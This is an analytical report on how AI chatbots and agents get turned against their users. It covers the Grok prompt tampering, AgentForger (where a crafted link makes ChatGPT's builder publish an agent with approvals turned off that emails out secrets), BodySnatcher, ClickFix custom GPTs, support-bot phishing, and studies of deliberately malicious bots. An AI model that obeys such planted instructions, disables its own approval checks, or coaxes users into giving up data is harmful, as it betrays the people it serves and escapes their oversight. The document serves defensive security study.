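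Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document Grok's replies, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photograph from a dog show and the question "is this true?" and got an answer about white farmers. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that the answers made nearly identical points, although a chatbot's replies normally vary. She concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response and made it appear far more often than intended.

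If Golbeck is right, users noticed mainly because the person who made the change was careless. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer. The bot's replies were also public, so reporters could read hundreds of them and see the pattern. A customer in a private chat with her phone company can't compare her conversation with anyone else's.

xAI restored the earlier prompt but did not publish the altered text in its statement. Some users got Grok to repeat what it presented as its temporary instructions, which reportedly included a general distrust of "mainstream narratives". The Decoder suggested that this might explain why Grok also questioned, on 15 May, whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. That is plausible, but a chatbot can invent instructions when someone asks for them, so its own account is weak evidence.

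It is also unclear who made the change. The Associated Press reported that it was an employee, and xAI implied the same by promising to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. But the company named nobody and, unlike in February, did not describe the person. Grok's joking reply on X, which attributed the change to a "rogue employee", is not evidence.

xAI said that someone had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes. It did not explain how. Perhaps the person could write directly to the live prompt, in which case xAI needed to remove that access. Or perhaps the person was able to approve their own change, which a rule requiring a second reviewer would address. Without knowing which it was, outsiders had no way to judge whether xAI's repair would work.

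The company announced three controls on 15 May:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could read and comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A monitoring team would work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

### The new controls in July 2025

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had unexpectedly added old instructions to Grok's prompt. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore tended to copy the extremism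 of the users who addressed it.

xAI did not describe this update as unauthorised, and somebody may well have reviewed it. But it changed the program that assembles the prompt. A reviewer who looked only at edits to the prompt's text would have had nothing to reject. The same gap could exist at any company that has a careful approval process for its bot's instructions but lets developers change the surrounding code more freely. To close it, a reviewer would have to check the complete prompt that the model receives, after all the code has run.

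xAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem either. A copy of the company's full statement, posted under the title *Groks instructies*, describes standard checks of Grok's behaviour, including tests of its prompt against the range of users on X. xAI did not explain whether it had run them on this update. Afterwards it added further checks before release and more monitoring.

The monitoring team should have been on duty that night. According to the same statement, xAI noticed undesired responses on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate, but didn't disable Grok on X until 3:13 p.m. The bot therefore kept posting for at least three hours after staff knew something was wrong, and the update was live for 16 hours. Sixteen members of Congress wrote in a letter to Musk, published by the U.S. Senate (2025), that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.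 Attackers using a phishing message would need far less time than that to collect a useful number of passwords.

The lawmakers also asked which checks xAI had put in place after May. The company had promised the checks without describing them.

Of the three controls, publication has the most detailed record, and that record is mixed. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added an instruction to its public prompts telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Verge reported this on 7 July, the day before the worst posts, so outsiders saw the change in time to object. Czopek links the new instruction to the antisemitic replies, whereas xAI blamed the old instructions. Both could have contributed.

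The old instructions were harder for outsiders to spot. At least one of them, about not deferring to mainstream authority, had been on GitHub in May. But the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was missing from the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Otherwise, the public can read only what an employee posts. That gives little protection against an insider, who is unlikely to publish a malicious edit.

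The delays continued at least into late August 2025, when xAI apparently added instructions against misuse and published them only later, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released its prompts and that, of the eight AI companies compared, only xAI and Anthropic released any. But at the end of May 2026, *grok-prompts*, a page on the software project tracker SourcePulse, showed no updates to the collection for six months. If the tracker was right, either Grok's prompts had stayed the same for half a year, which seems unlikely, or xAI had stopped keeping its promise.

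Old prompts are useful to investigators. New York Times reporters used them to recreate earlier versions of Grok and compare their answers to 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. A company that keeps every version of its bot's prompt could run a similar comparison after a suspected intrusion.

A prompt history can't show every change, though. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt. The Decoder suspected further training or some adjustment on xAI's servers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such methods.

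Whoever made the February and May changes to Grok had the access an insider would need to try making it ask users for passwords, and could have reached everyone who tagged the bot. As far as is known, nobody used the altered Grok this way.

### A link that built an agent

The people who changed Grok presumably already had some access to its prompt. In Zenity's attack on ChatGPT Workspace Agents, the attacker needed no such access because the attack worked through an employee's browser.

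ChatGPT Workspace Agents lets a company's staff build agents for repeated tasks, such as sorting requests or following up on meetings. An employee describes the agent to a builder chatbot, which sets it up. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an agent can use apps such as Slack and Google Drive, run on a schedule and act through the employee's own accounts. By default, it must ask for approval during a run before it sends, edits or posts anything, but the employee can change this setting to "Never ask".

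Normally, the employee has several chances to stop something harmful. She writes the description, reviews the proposed setup, chooses which apps to connect, tests the agent and decides whether to publish it. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes an attack in which one click could replace all of these steps, which is why Zenity named it AgentForger.

A web link can carry extra information for the page it opens, such as a search term. OpenAI's builder accepted instructions from such links and carried them out as soon as the page loaded, as though the employee had typed them. Suppose a sales manager at the phone company receives an email recommending a time-saving agent template. The link leads to the real ChatGPT website, so checking the address does not help her. When she clicks it, the builder starts following the attacker's instructions in her name.

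In Zenity's test, the builder created an agent and connected it to the apps that the victim had already linked to ChatGPT. No consent screen appeared, because she had consented when she first linked them. The builder then turned off the approval requests for her email, published the agent and set it to run every five minutes. It also started a preview, which ran the agent on her real accounts with the approval requests already off.

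From then on, the agent checked her inbox for messages from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. Closing the browser tab would not have stopped it.

The first part of this attack is cross-site request forgery, an old technique in which a link or web page makes a logged-in browser send a request the user never intended. Websites usually defend against it by asking for confirmation or requiring a secret value that an outside link can't supply, but the builder did neither. In older attacks, the forged request might change one setting or make one payment. Here it created an agent that could keep following instructions.

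The second weakness was that the builder would change the approval settings on request. OpenAI required approval by default, which could protect an employee from an agent's mistakes, but an attacker who controlled the builder's instructions could remove that requirement.

OpenAI also lets builders restrict what an agent may do with an app, such as by letting it email only addresses at one company. That rule could have stopped the agent from sending its results to the attacker. But the builder sets these rules separately for each agent, and an attacker would have no reason to add one.

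### Who was exposed to AgentForger

The attack worked only if the employee was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents, had already connected at least one app, and clicked the link. The attacker did not need her password or two-factor code because she had already used both to log in.

Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) states that every organisation using Workspace Agents with connected business apps was exposed until OpenAI's fix. Within those organisations, probably not every employee was exposed. OpenAI lets administrators decide separately who may use agents and who may build them, so an employee who could only use agents presumably could not have built one by clicking a link. A company that let only a small team build agents would have had fewer people for an attacker to fool. The product was also off by default for Enterprise customers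 at launch.

Zenity tested about a dozen uses of the forged agent. In the tests that The Decoder describes in *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the agent mapped the organisation's staff and projects, found a database password in Slack and emailed it to the attacker. It also used the victim's Microsoft Teams account to ask her colleagues to confirm a new login system on a page the attacker controlled.

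That last test resembles the false login request in the Rogue Agent demonstration, except that the message would seem to come from a colleague, not a chatbot. The fake login page had an outside address, so a recipient who checked the link might have noticed the deception. Zenity did not measure how many people would have believed the message.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes the forged agent as completely invisible to the victim's organisation, which is too strong. The builder opened in the employee's own browser, and according to OpenAI's guide, agents appear in the ChatGPT sidebar and in a list of those the employee has built, so she could have found it if she had looked. But a busy person might close the page and forget about it, and an agent with a dull name could go unnoticed in that list for months.

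Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity published its findings on 23 July. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reported that nobody had detected any abuse.

Four days is very fast, especially compared with the seven months Google took to fix Rogue Agent, but OpenAI's repair was probably much simpler. It closed the route from an outside link to the builder. Zenity does not report any change to the second weakness, which is that the builder can turn off approvals when told to. Someone who took over an employee's ChatGPT session another way, such as with a stolen login cookie, could presumably still build an agent with its approvals off.

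### Acting as someone else without logging in

Many companies use ServiceNow's software for internal support requests. Aaron Costello of AppOmni discovered a flaw in it, called BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), that let an outsider who knew an employee's email address act as that employee through the chatbot interface, even if the employee was not logged in. According to GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), the outsider could do anything the employee had permission to do. The flaw affected ServiceNow's Virtual Agent API and its Now Assist AI Agents, and ServiceNow rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. In October 2025, the company updated most of the systems it hosts, but customers who run the software themselves had to install the update. CISA's assessment in January 2026 listed no exploitation.

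Email addresses are rarely secret, and an administrator's is often easy to guess. If the employee had permission to change agents, an outsider might have gained that permission too. In either case, the attacker could have had a developer's powers without knowing the developer's password, and multi-factor authentication would not have stopped the attack.

Strong logins are still worthwhile, but a platform also needs to check again when someone makes a dangerous change. Before publishing an agent or switching off its approvals, it could require the employee to confirm the change on a screen that the builder can't operate. For an agent that serves customers, it could also require a second person to agree. The sales manager at the phone company would then have seen a request to publish an agent she had never asked for, before that agent could read any of her email.

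## Custom GPTs and support bots: phishing from a trusted address

Zenity's malicious link opened the real ChatGPT website. In September 2026 criminals used the same website in an attack that infected people's computers. ChatGPT lets users build and share their own chatbots, so the criminals didn't have to tamper with anyone else's. Researchers have demonstrated similar deceptions with emails from companies' support addresses and with an agent on a Microsoft web page.

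### The false outage notice on chatgpt.com

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with particular instructions, files and tools. Other people can open it on the ChatGPT website. SC Media's *Malicious ChatGPT Custom GPTs lead to ClickFix attack* describes two malicious ones, both named "Plus 5.6". Huntress, the security firm that had lost data in the Klue breach three months earlier, discovered them.

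The attackers bought a Google advertisement that appeared above the ordinary results when someone searched for "chatgpt". People who clicked it reached a chat page on chatgpt.com, where they could type a question as usual. The bot answered every question by saying that the main domain was having availability problems and offering a link to a "backup domain".

The link led to a page on Google Sites, Google's website builder, that showed a fake CAPTCHA with instructions to copy a command and run it in Windows. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix because the attacker invents a problem and persuades the visitor to fix it by running the command.

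The command installed a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. This one let the attacker see the victim's screen, listen through the microphone and search files. It started through a genuine, signed Canon program and restored its startup settings if someone deleted them.

Much of the deception came from the setting, because the visitor had searched for ChatGPT and reached its real website. TechRadar's *Hackers host fake ChatGPT model on its official website* points out that "Plus 5.6" sounds like a name OpenAI might use, particularly to people who don't follow its products. The bot's dull message probably helped too, since a model trained to refuse harmful requests would have had little reason to refuse to repeat an outage notice.

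There were some clues that the bot was a scam. According to ETV Bharat's *Hackers Exploit ChatGPT Custom GPTs In ClickFix Malware Attacks* (2026), the attackers presented it as the work of a "community builder". TechRadar adds that OpenAI would hardly need Google to host its backup site, and could have redirected visitors automatically. Odder still, the page reporting the trouble was on the main domain and working normally.

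### Forty incidents, two of them through a custom GPT

Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents that it traced to the Google Sites page and confirmed that two came through a custom GPT, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (2026). Reports that the fake bots infected 40 people therefore overstate the evidence. Some of the other 38 incidents may also have come through a custom GPT without leaving proof, or the attackers may have had other links to the page. The campaign presumably had more victims, since the 40 incidents are only those that Huntress handled.

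OpenAI removed the first bot on 25 September, after Huntress reported it. On 27 September, Huntress found a second bot with the same name, which delivered the same malware through a different installer. SC Media reported that both bots appeared to be gone by the afternoon of 29 September, whereas Help Net Security found the second still online that day but no longer sending visitors to the harmful page. The two outlets may have checked at different times. The attackers had replaced the deleted bot within two days, and Huntress found another installer ready on their server.

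Custom GPTs are the latest way of doing this. Huntress' overview *The AI Attack Surface* (August 2026) describes nine months of attacks that used pages on real AI websites. In one, people searching for how to clear disk space on a Mac found shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations with instructions that installed password-stealing malware. In July, a campaign that began with a fake download page on claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot, hit more than 29 organisations. Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026) describes a shared ChatGPT conversation that resembled an outage notice, much like the message from Plus 5.6.

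A campaign that began with the fixed page on claude.ai targeted at least 29 organisations, while Huntress could tie only two incidents to the bots. These figures don't support the idea that a bot that replies to the visitor is more convincing than a fixed page.

### A support bot that emailed other people

The September attackers used a bot of their own. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, tested whether an outsider could get a similar result from a real company's customer-service bot. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the findings he presented at the DEF CON security conference. It doesn't name the companies and reports no criminal use of the flaws.

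Many chatbots offer to email a transcript of the conversation. The email comes from the company and includes whatever the visitor typed. If the bot doesn't check that the email address belongs to the visitor, anyone can use it to send text to a stranger. For example, an attacker could open a phone company's chat, type a warning about an unpaid bill with a link to a fake payment page, and have the transcript sent to one of the company's customers.

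The customer might well notice that the email is a copy of a chat she never had. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams would not treat the feature by itself as an urgent problem.

One bot had a more serious flaw. It also let people continue the conversation by email, and it identified them by the sender's address, which is easy to forge. De Ceukelaire emailed the bot a simple instruction while posing as the victim, and the bot sent the victim a phishing email from the company's support address.

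Email providers try to catch impostors by checking whether the sending server has permission to use the address. That check would not protect the victim here, because the company's own system sent the message. It could help the company reject the forged request, but only if the bot used the same address that the mail system checked. De Ceukelaire found a way to make the mail system check one address while the bot used another.

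The consequences were worse when a bot could look up bills or change account details, because a forged email could make it do so for the wrong person. In some instances De Ceukelaire also received a copy of the bot's answer, so he could have read a customer's private data without speaking to her.

De Ceukelaire also found that an ordinary user account could give him a little influence over what a bot told other customers, though less than edit rights would. Some bots answer questions using pages that a program has collected from the company's website. In one example, the program didn't distinguish official help pages from comments on the company's forum. He posted a comment about a discount code that didn't exist, and the bot could then cite it to customers who asked about discounts. In another, he put instructions in a public user profile that would take effect when a customer typed a certain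 phrase.

De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. Companies don't usually pay for flaws they can't confirm, so this is decent evidence that the problems were real. But the total covers all his techniques, and the article doesn't say how many bots he tested or how many resisted. A company therefore can't use the total to estimate how likely its own bot is to have the transcript flaw.

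Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, notes that even a bot with no prompt injection problem can be misused if it acts without checking who is asking. A company can check for this weakness fairly easily. Heaton suggests listing every action the bot can take and asking the supplier how it verifies the sender of an email.

### CoPhish: a sign-in button that gave away access

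Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets people build agents with little programming and share them through a demonstration page on copilotstudio.microsoft.com. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) shows how such an agent could trick someone into giving an attacker access to her email. Datadog's article describes a demonstration with a test user, though SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* calls it a campaign.

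Suppose an employee of the phone company receives a link to the attacker's agent. The address belongs to Microsoft, and the page resembles Microsoft's own Copilot assistant. The agent prompts her to log in. The agent's builder chooses where the "Login" button leads. In the demonstration, it led to Microsoft's genuine consent screen, where the attacker's application requested permission to read and send the user's email.

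If she accepts, Microsoft issues an access token with those permissions. The agent receives it once she copies a numeric code into the chat, which looks odd but is a normal part of signing in to these agents. The attacker has added a step that then sends the token to an outside server. After that the agent works normally, so she has no obvious reason to worry.

The attacker doesn't need her password. Her company would also struggle to spot the theft in her web traffic, because the token travels from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's without passing through her computer. The Drift intruders stole tokens that companies had granted to a real product, whereas in CoPhish the victim grants one to the attacker.

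From July 2025, Microsoft's default policy stopped ordinary users from giving applications broad access to their files. They could still grant access to email, chats, calendars and notes if the application was registered inside their own organisation. An attacker who wanted an ordinary employee's email therefore first needed an account in that organisation, but almost any account would work because regular members could register applications by default.

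The policy didn't apply to administrators who manage applications, so an attacker with no access to the company could ask one of them to approve any of these permissions, including those that ordinary users couldn't grant.

Microsoft told the news site BleepingComputer that it was "taking action to address it through future product updates", according to a copy of the story in Digitpatrox's *New CoPhish attack steals OAuth tokens via Copilot Studio agents*. Microsoft had separately announced a stricter default policy for late October 2025. Datadog expected this policy to stop ordinary users from granting any of the permissions in its demonstration except access to OneNote notes. Administrators would remain exempt.

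When Datadog Security Labs last revised its article, on 28 October 2025, it still described Microsoft's stricter default policy as a future change. A company should check which permissions its employees can grant rather than assume the new default protects it. It can also set a stricter policy than Microsoft's and stop ordinary employees from registering applications.

A consent policy solves only part of the problem, because the "Login" button in Datadog's demonstration could lead to any website. An attacker could have sent the employee to a fake login page and collected her password.

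### How this compares with a developer's login

None of these attacks required a login with edit rights to the victim company's chatbot. The September attackers used a feature that OpenAI offers its customers. De Ceukelaire needed only public access and the victim's email address for the phishing message. A CoPhish attacker could build the agent with a trial licence for Copilot Studio, but also needed an account in the target organisation to reach its ordinary employees.

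The September attackers had to pay for advertisements to find victims, and a CoPhish attacker has to get someone to open a link. An intruder with a developer's login can wait for customers who come to the company's chatbot on their own and may already have typed in their account numbers. Plus 5.6, by contrast, had no information about its visitors and gave them all the same message.

An attacker's own bot is also easier to shut down than a compromised company bot. OpenAI could delete Plus 5.6 without inconveniencing anyone, but a company that suspects its billing agent has been compromised has to decide whether to shut down a service that customers are using.

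Edit rights would also make CoPhish more dangerous. Copilot Studio lets an agent's developers change its sign-in process, so someone with a developer's stolen login could presumably add the token-forwarding step to an agent that employees already use. They would then see the usual page and approve the usual application. The stolen tokens would carry the permissions the real agent requests, which might be few for a helpdesk bot or many for an assistant that manages email. Datadog didn't test this on a company's working agent.

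### What a genuine address proves

A correct web address and a secure connection show that a page comes from the domain's owner or a service acting for it, but not who wrote the page. The phone company or one of its suppliers normally writes the pages on its website, while anyone with an account may have written a page on chatgpt.com.

AI companies give some indication that users made this content. Claude's public pages carry the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified", and Datadog's agent displayed the icon of Microsoft Power Platform, the wider product that includes Copilot Studio. These signals are weak for someone who has come to ask a question and doesn't know that strangers can publish there. A separate domain for users' creations would be clearer. GitHub, for example, publishes its users' websites under github.io and keeps github.com for its own service.

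The same limit applies to email. If a message really comes from a support address, the company's system sent it, but a stranger may have written the text.

Checking the address is still worthwhile, especially when a chatbot sends someone to another page. Visitors to Plus 5.6 could have noticed that the backup site was on a Google address. But the check fails if the deception happens on the genuine site, as it did in the Dialogflow demonstration, or on a real Microsoft consent screen.

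The user then has to judge the request itself. Help Net Security advises that no legitimate website or CAPTCHA will ever ask someone to paste a command into a terminal. That is always true of CAPTCHAs and a good rule for most office workers, but software developers do install programs this way from legitimate websites. One lure that Huntress found on claude.ai was a fake Apple Support installation guide with a command for the reader to paste in.

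Login and consent requests are harder to judge because real services make them every day. The most useful information on a consent screen is probably the list of permissions. For example, a chatbot that only answers questions about holiday allowance doesn't need permission to send email from an employee's account.

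## Experiments on whether people notice a malicious chatbot

If users have to judge a chatbot's requests for themselves, it matters how well they can do it. Experiments can help measure this because the researchers know how many people they recruited. For Plus 5.6, the malicious custom GPT, nobody knows how many visitors besides the victims read its false outage notice and left.

In 2025 two research teams published experiments with chatbots they had secretly set up to work against the user. One team's bots asked for personal information, and the other's gave harmful security advice. Most participants complied, many while feeling that something was wrong. Neither team asked anyone for the password to a real account, so the results apply only indirectly to a hijacked company chatbot.

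### Twelve chatbots that asked for personal information

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which each person chatted with one randomly assigned bot about any topic they liked. Six hundred people completed it through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers kept 502 after dropping those who failed attention checks, barely used the bot or answered the questionnaire carelessly. They told participants only that the study was about their experience with the chatbot, and explained its real purpose afterwards.

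The team made twelve bots by combining three freely downloadable language models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3) with four conversation strategies:

- The benign bot simply chatted.
- The direct bot asked openly for personal information at every turn.
- The user-benefit bot gave a useful answer and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal bot did the same, but it also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

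The bots' strategies differed only in their system prompts, so someone with permission to edit a company's chatbot could make the same kind of change. The models would have refused a plain instruction to collect personal details, but the researchers found wording that avoided a refusal.

The researchers counted disclosures with NuExtract, a language model built to pull specific facts out of text. They used it to search every conversation for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers, and each conversation's score was the number of items found. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results agreed well with NuExtract's (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

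This score gives a hobby the same weight as a credit card number, and a false name the same weight as a real one. Participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country. They were less likely to mention their income or health.

### What people told the bots

All three malicious strategies collected significantly more than the benign one. The direct and user-benefit bots collected the most, with no significant difference between them, and the reciprocal bots fell between those two and the benign bots. The researchers had expected the user-benefit bots to collect the most. The direct bots may have matched them because they were more helpful than intended. In 54% of their conversations, the direct bots answered the user's question before asking for anything, although nobody had told them to.

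The larger Llama model collected more than either smaller model. People were more likely to feel that it asked for too much, but they didn't rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. Mistral often stopped asking after two or three exchanges, which probably explains why it collected the least.

The direct and user-benefit bots collected the most information, even though the people who used them noticed the questions. Participants rated these bots as riskier than the others and their questions as less relevant. They expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct bots and a fifth of those with the user-benefit bots, and one participant felt "interrogated".

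The reciprocal bots caused much less unease. On average, people trusted them about as much as they trusted the benign bots and found their questions about as relevant. A few disliked the stories about other people because they seemed inauthentic coming from a machine, and one asked why something that was "just an AI" needed to know.

The researchers asked participants about risk and trust, but not whether they suspected that somebody had built the bot to harvest their data. A company therefore can't use the trial to estimate what share of users would recognise a malicious bot.

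### Why the researchers call the reciprocal bot the most effective

When Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, they mean that it was the best at collecting information without putting people off. The claim would otherwise seem to contradict their own count. In discussing the trial's limits, they describe what the reciprocal bots obtained as "less but more truthful data".

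The researchers sampled 70 people who admitted giving the bot false information and compared what they had told it with the ages, countries and some other details that Prolific already held. Of these people, 41 had disclosed something that the researchers could check, and 40 of those 41 had given false details. Sixteen of the 40 had used a direct bot, 17 a user-benefit bot, four a reciprocal bot and three a benign bot.

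The groups were similar in size, so this is decent evidence that the reciprocal bots provoked less lying than the other malicious bots. The benign bots' low figure is less informative because those bots rarely asked for anything people might want to lie about.

Zhan and colleagues don't report how many true details each type of bot collected, so either the direct or the reciprocal bots might have collected more. For example, a direct bot that got ten details from each person, four of them false, would still collect one more true detail per person than a reciprocal bot that got five, all true.

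How to judge a malicious chatbot's effectiveness depends on what the attacker wants. Someone building marketing profiles could probably tolerate many false answers. An intruder who had taken over the phone company's billing bot would care more about avoiding complaints and would have no use for a false password. The reciprocal bot's friendly manner would be more useful to that intruder than a few extra details such as hobbies and job titles.

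### The web form and the "12.5 times" figure

To test whether a chatbot gets people to disclose more than an ordinary web form does, the researchers gave another 50 people a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for details such as age, income and religion. Only 12 people (24%) provided anything. By comparison, among people who had used the larger Llama model, 39 of 40 disclosed something to the user-benefit bot and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal bot.

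The gap is large, but the comparison favours the chatbots. The form had a button for continuing without giving any information, whereas ignoring a chatbot's question takes a little more effort. The researchers also chose these two bots because they had been the most successful at getting people to disclose information. The form's users joined separately, so they weren't part of the original random assignment. Many real websites make some fields compulsory, and such a form would presumably get details from far more than 24% of the people who wanted the service.

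Zhan and colleagues also compare response rates that measure different things. The 84% and 88% for the two bots are the shares of personal questions that people answered, while the 6% for the form is the share of people who filled in every field. Three people did so, and all three gave false information.

The best-known figure from the trial is that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. It comes from King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), and doesn't appear in the text of the paper. The release doesn't show how the figure was calculated, but it presumably compares one of the malicious bots with a benign one.

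If so, the ratio is large partly because most people told the benign bots almost nothing. For example, if people gave a benign bot 0.4 details on average, a malicious bot that collected an average of five would have 12.5 times as many. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker would learn about any one person.

### A security adviser that turned bad

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested a chatbot closer to a company's internal helpdesk bot. They recruited 15 people who knew Windows but were not security professionals, and told them they were trying out a new security chatbot. Participants imagined that an employer had sent them a laptop to set up for working from home. Their five tasks were to choose a password, configure the firewall, set up antivirus software, decide whether to encrypt the drive, and set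 the screen lock.

Participants worked on a real copy of Windows running on another machine, so the researchers could check which settings participants had changed instead of relying on self-reports. Some of the records were lost because of technical faults.

For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give harmful advice. They varied the order of the tasks so that each topic sometimes came before the switch and sometimes after it. The harmful version recommended passwords of three or four characters, for instance, and claimed that modern practice no longer required long ones. It also told people to run several antivirus programs at once, leave the drive unencrypted and turn off the screen lock.

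Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three didn't follow any. None of them reported suspecting a deception before the researchers revealed it.

Lit and colleagues also count 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks as completed using the wrong advice. The other figures add up to 20, since eight people followed both pieces of bad advice and four followed one. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the 16 may leave out tasks where people followed only part of the advice or said they hadn't finished. On either count, people followed the bad advice in more than half of the tasks.

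### Following advice despite doubting it

After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot's instructions were. The researchers classed 8 of 42 ratings of the good bot as distrustful, compared with 17 of 28 for the bad one. They classified middling ratings partly by what participants had done, so the figures don't measure opinion alone, but trust clearly fell when the advice turned bad.

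Participants who doubted the chatbot's advice often followed it anyway. One doubted the password advice because the bot couldn't justify it, but still made a password from a friend's name and a pet's name. Another had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but carried them out, having never configured a firewall. They had a task to finish and no other source of expert help.

Whether people rejected bad advice depended much on its topic. Most rejected the advice to turn off the screen lock, because the danger of leaving customers' addresses on an unattended screen is obvious. Running two antivirus programs sounds sensible because the second seems to add protection, so only people who had learned otherwise were likely to object.

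Participants also tended to judge the bot by whether its directions worked. If it correctly described where to find a Windows setting, they trusted it more, even when its advice about that setting was harmful. One person's rating rose from two to three out of five after the bot recommended disabling the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the menu were accurate.

This is a problem for customers of a tampered company bot, because the bot would still answer most questions correctly, as the phone company's bot did for Nadia before it asked for her password.

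Lit and colleagues suggest that corporate chatbots show their sources by default, so that employees can check advice against company policy. This would help with accidental errors, but less against someone with permission to edit the bot, who could perhaps remove the sources or link to false ones. The researchers warn that an attacker might redirect such links to phishing pages.

### How much applies to a company's own chat

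Fifteen people are too few to estimate how often users in general would follow bad advice. Even if they had been a random sample, a result of 12 out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

The set-up probably raised the rate too. Participants had instructions in each task to act on the chatbot's advice, and no internet access to check it. The laptop wasn't theirs, so a weak password wouldn't harm them. Lit and colleagues reply that an employee would also feel expected to follow the company's chatbot. That seems fair for an internal helpdesk bot, but a customer asking about her bill isn't under that pressure and can close the window.

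Zhan's trial was much larger, and random assignment makes its comparisons between strategies fairly reliable. But its participants also knew they were in a study, and may have trusted the bot because they trusted the university. According to the paper, many people lied to the bot about details Prolific already had, which suggests they were treating it as a stranger rather than as part of the research. This is a good argument that their caution was real, but it doesn't show that they would be equally cautious with a company they have paid every month for years.

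A company's chatbot might well get more personal information from people than Zhan's bots did. Participants objected most when a question had nothing to do with the conversation, such as a request for their name and age when they wanted career advice. A billing bot has an obvious reason to ask for a name, an account number and a date of birth. People might still refuse to give it a password, since many have heard for years that they should never share one.

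The percentages therefore don't generalise, but some of the behaviour probably does. In both experiments people felt uneasy and complied anyway, which is a reason to prefer sign-in designs that don't rely on users noticing an attack. Lit's participants were better at rejecting advice when it conflicted with something they already knew. A company could give customers such knowledge by telling them in advance that its bot will never ask for a password, though neither team tested this kind of notice.

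### What other studies add about passwords

Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 chatbot users in the United States for *From Awareness to Practice*, a paper presented in February 2026. About 81% were uncomfortable sharing computer information, a category that included passwords, and 95% were uncomfortable sharing credit card numbers. But the survey asked about chatbots in general, and someone who would never tell ChatGPT her card number might give it to an airline's bot to change a flight.

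Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, came closer to measuring what people do. They had 84 people in China, mostly university students, ask chatbots for help with study, work and everyday life. Some of the bots had secret instructions to obtain a particular kind of information. Bots seeking "authenticating" information got some in 43.7% of conversations, while those seeking personal information in general got no authenticating information.

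The 43.7% figure is worrying, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of these disclosures were passwords, and they didn't check whether the information was real. In one conversation they describe, a participant chatted freely about an annoying system at work but refused to give the bot the system's password because company policy forbade it. One refusal can't prove much, but it fits Lit's finding that people resist more easily when they already have a rule or a fact to rely on.

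In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training, to write programs with ChatGPT, which the researchers had tampered with so that its code contained security flaws. In one version, they changed the settings of a compromised ChatGPT account, which belonged to a user rather than a chatbot's developer, and seven of eight participants submitted code with all the planted flaws. In the other, they used a malicious browser extension, and 10 of 13 participants did the same.

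Only two of the 21 participants reported anything odd, and neither recognised an attack. One submitted the flawed code anyway. The other submitted clean code but thought an earlier participant had left something on the clipboard.

Ryu's participants had a harder task than a bank customer would, because a flaw in a program can be a single wrong character, while a request for a password is in plain sight. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people don't expect a familiar chatbot to have been tampered with than that they would miss a phishing request. Participants who said they more often considered the possibility of malicious answers missed fewer flaws, but this could easily be chance, because the researchers tested several such relationships in a small group.

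Some recent work on stolen credentials does not involve human participants. *CredLeakBench* (2026), for example, tests whether AI assistants that log in to websites for users enter passwords on phishing pages.

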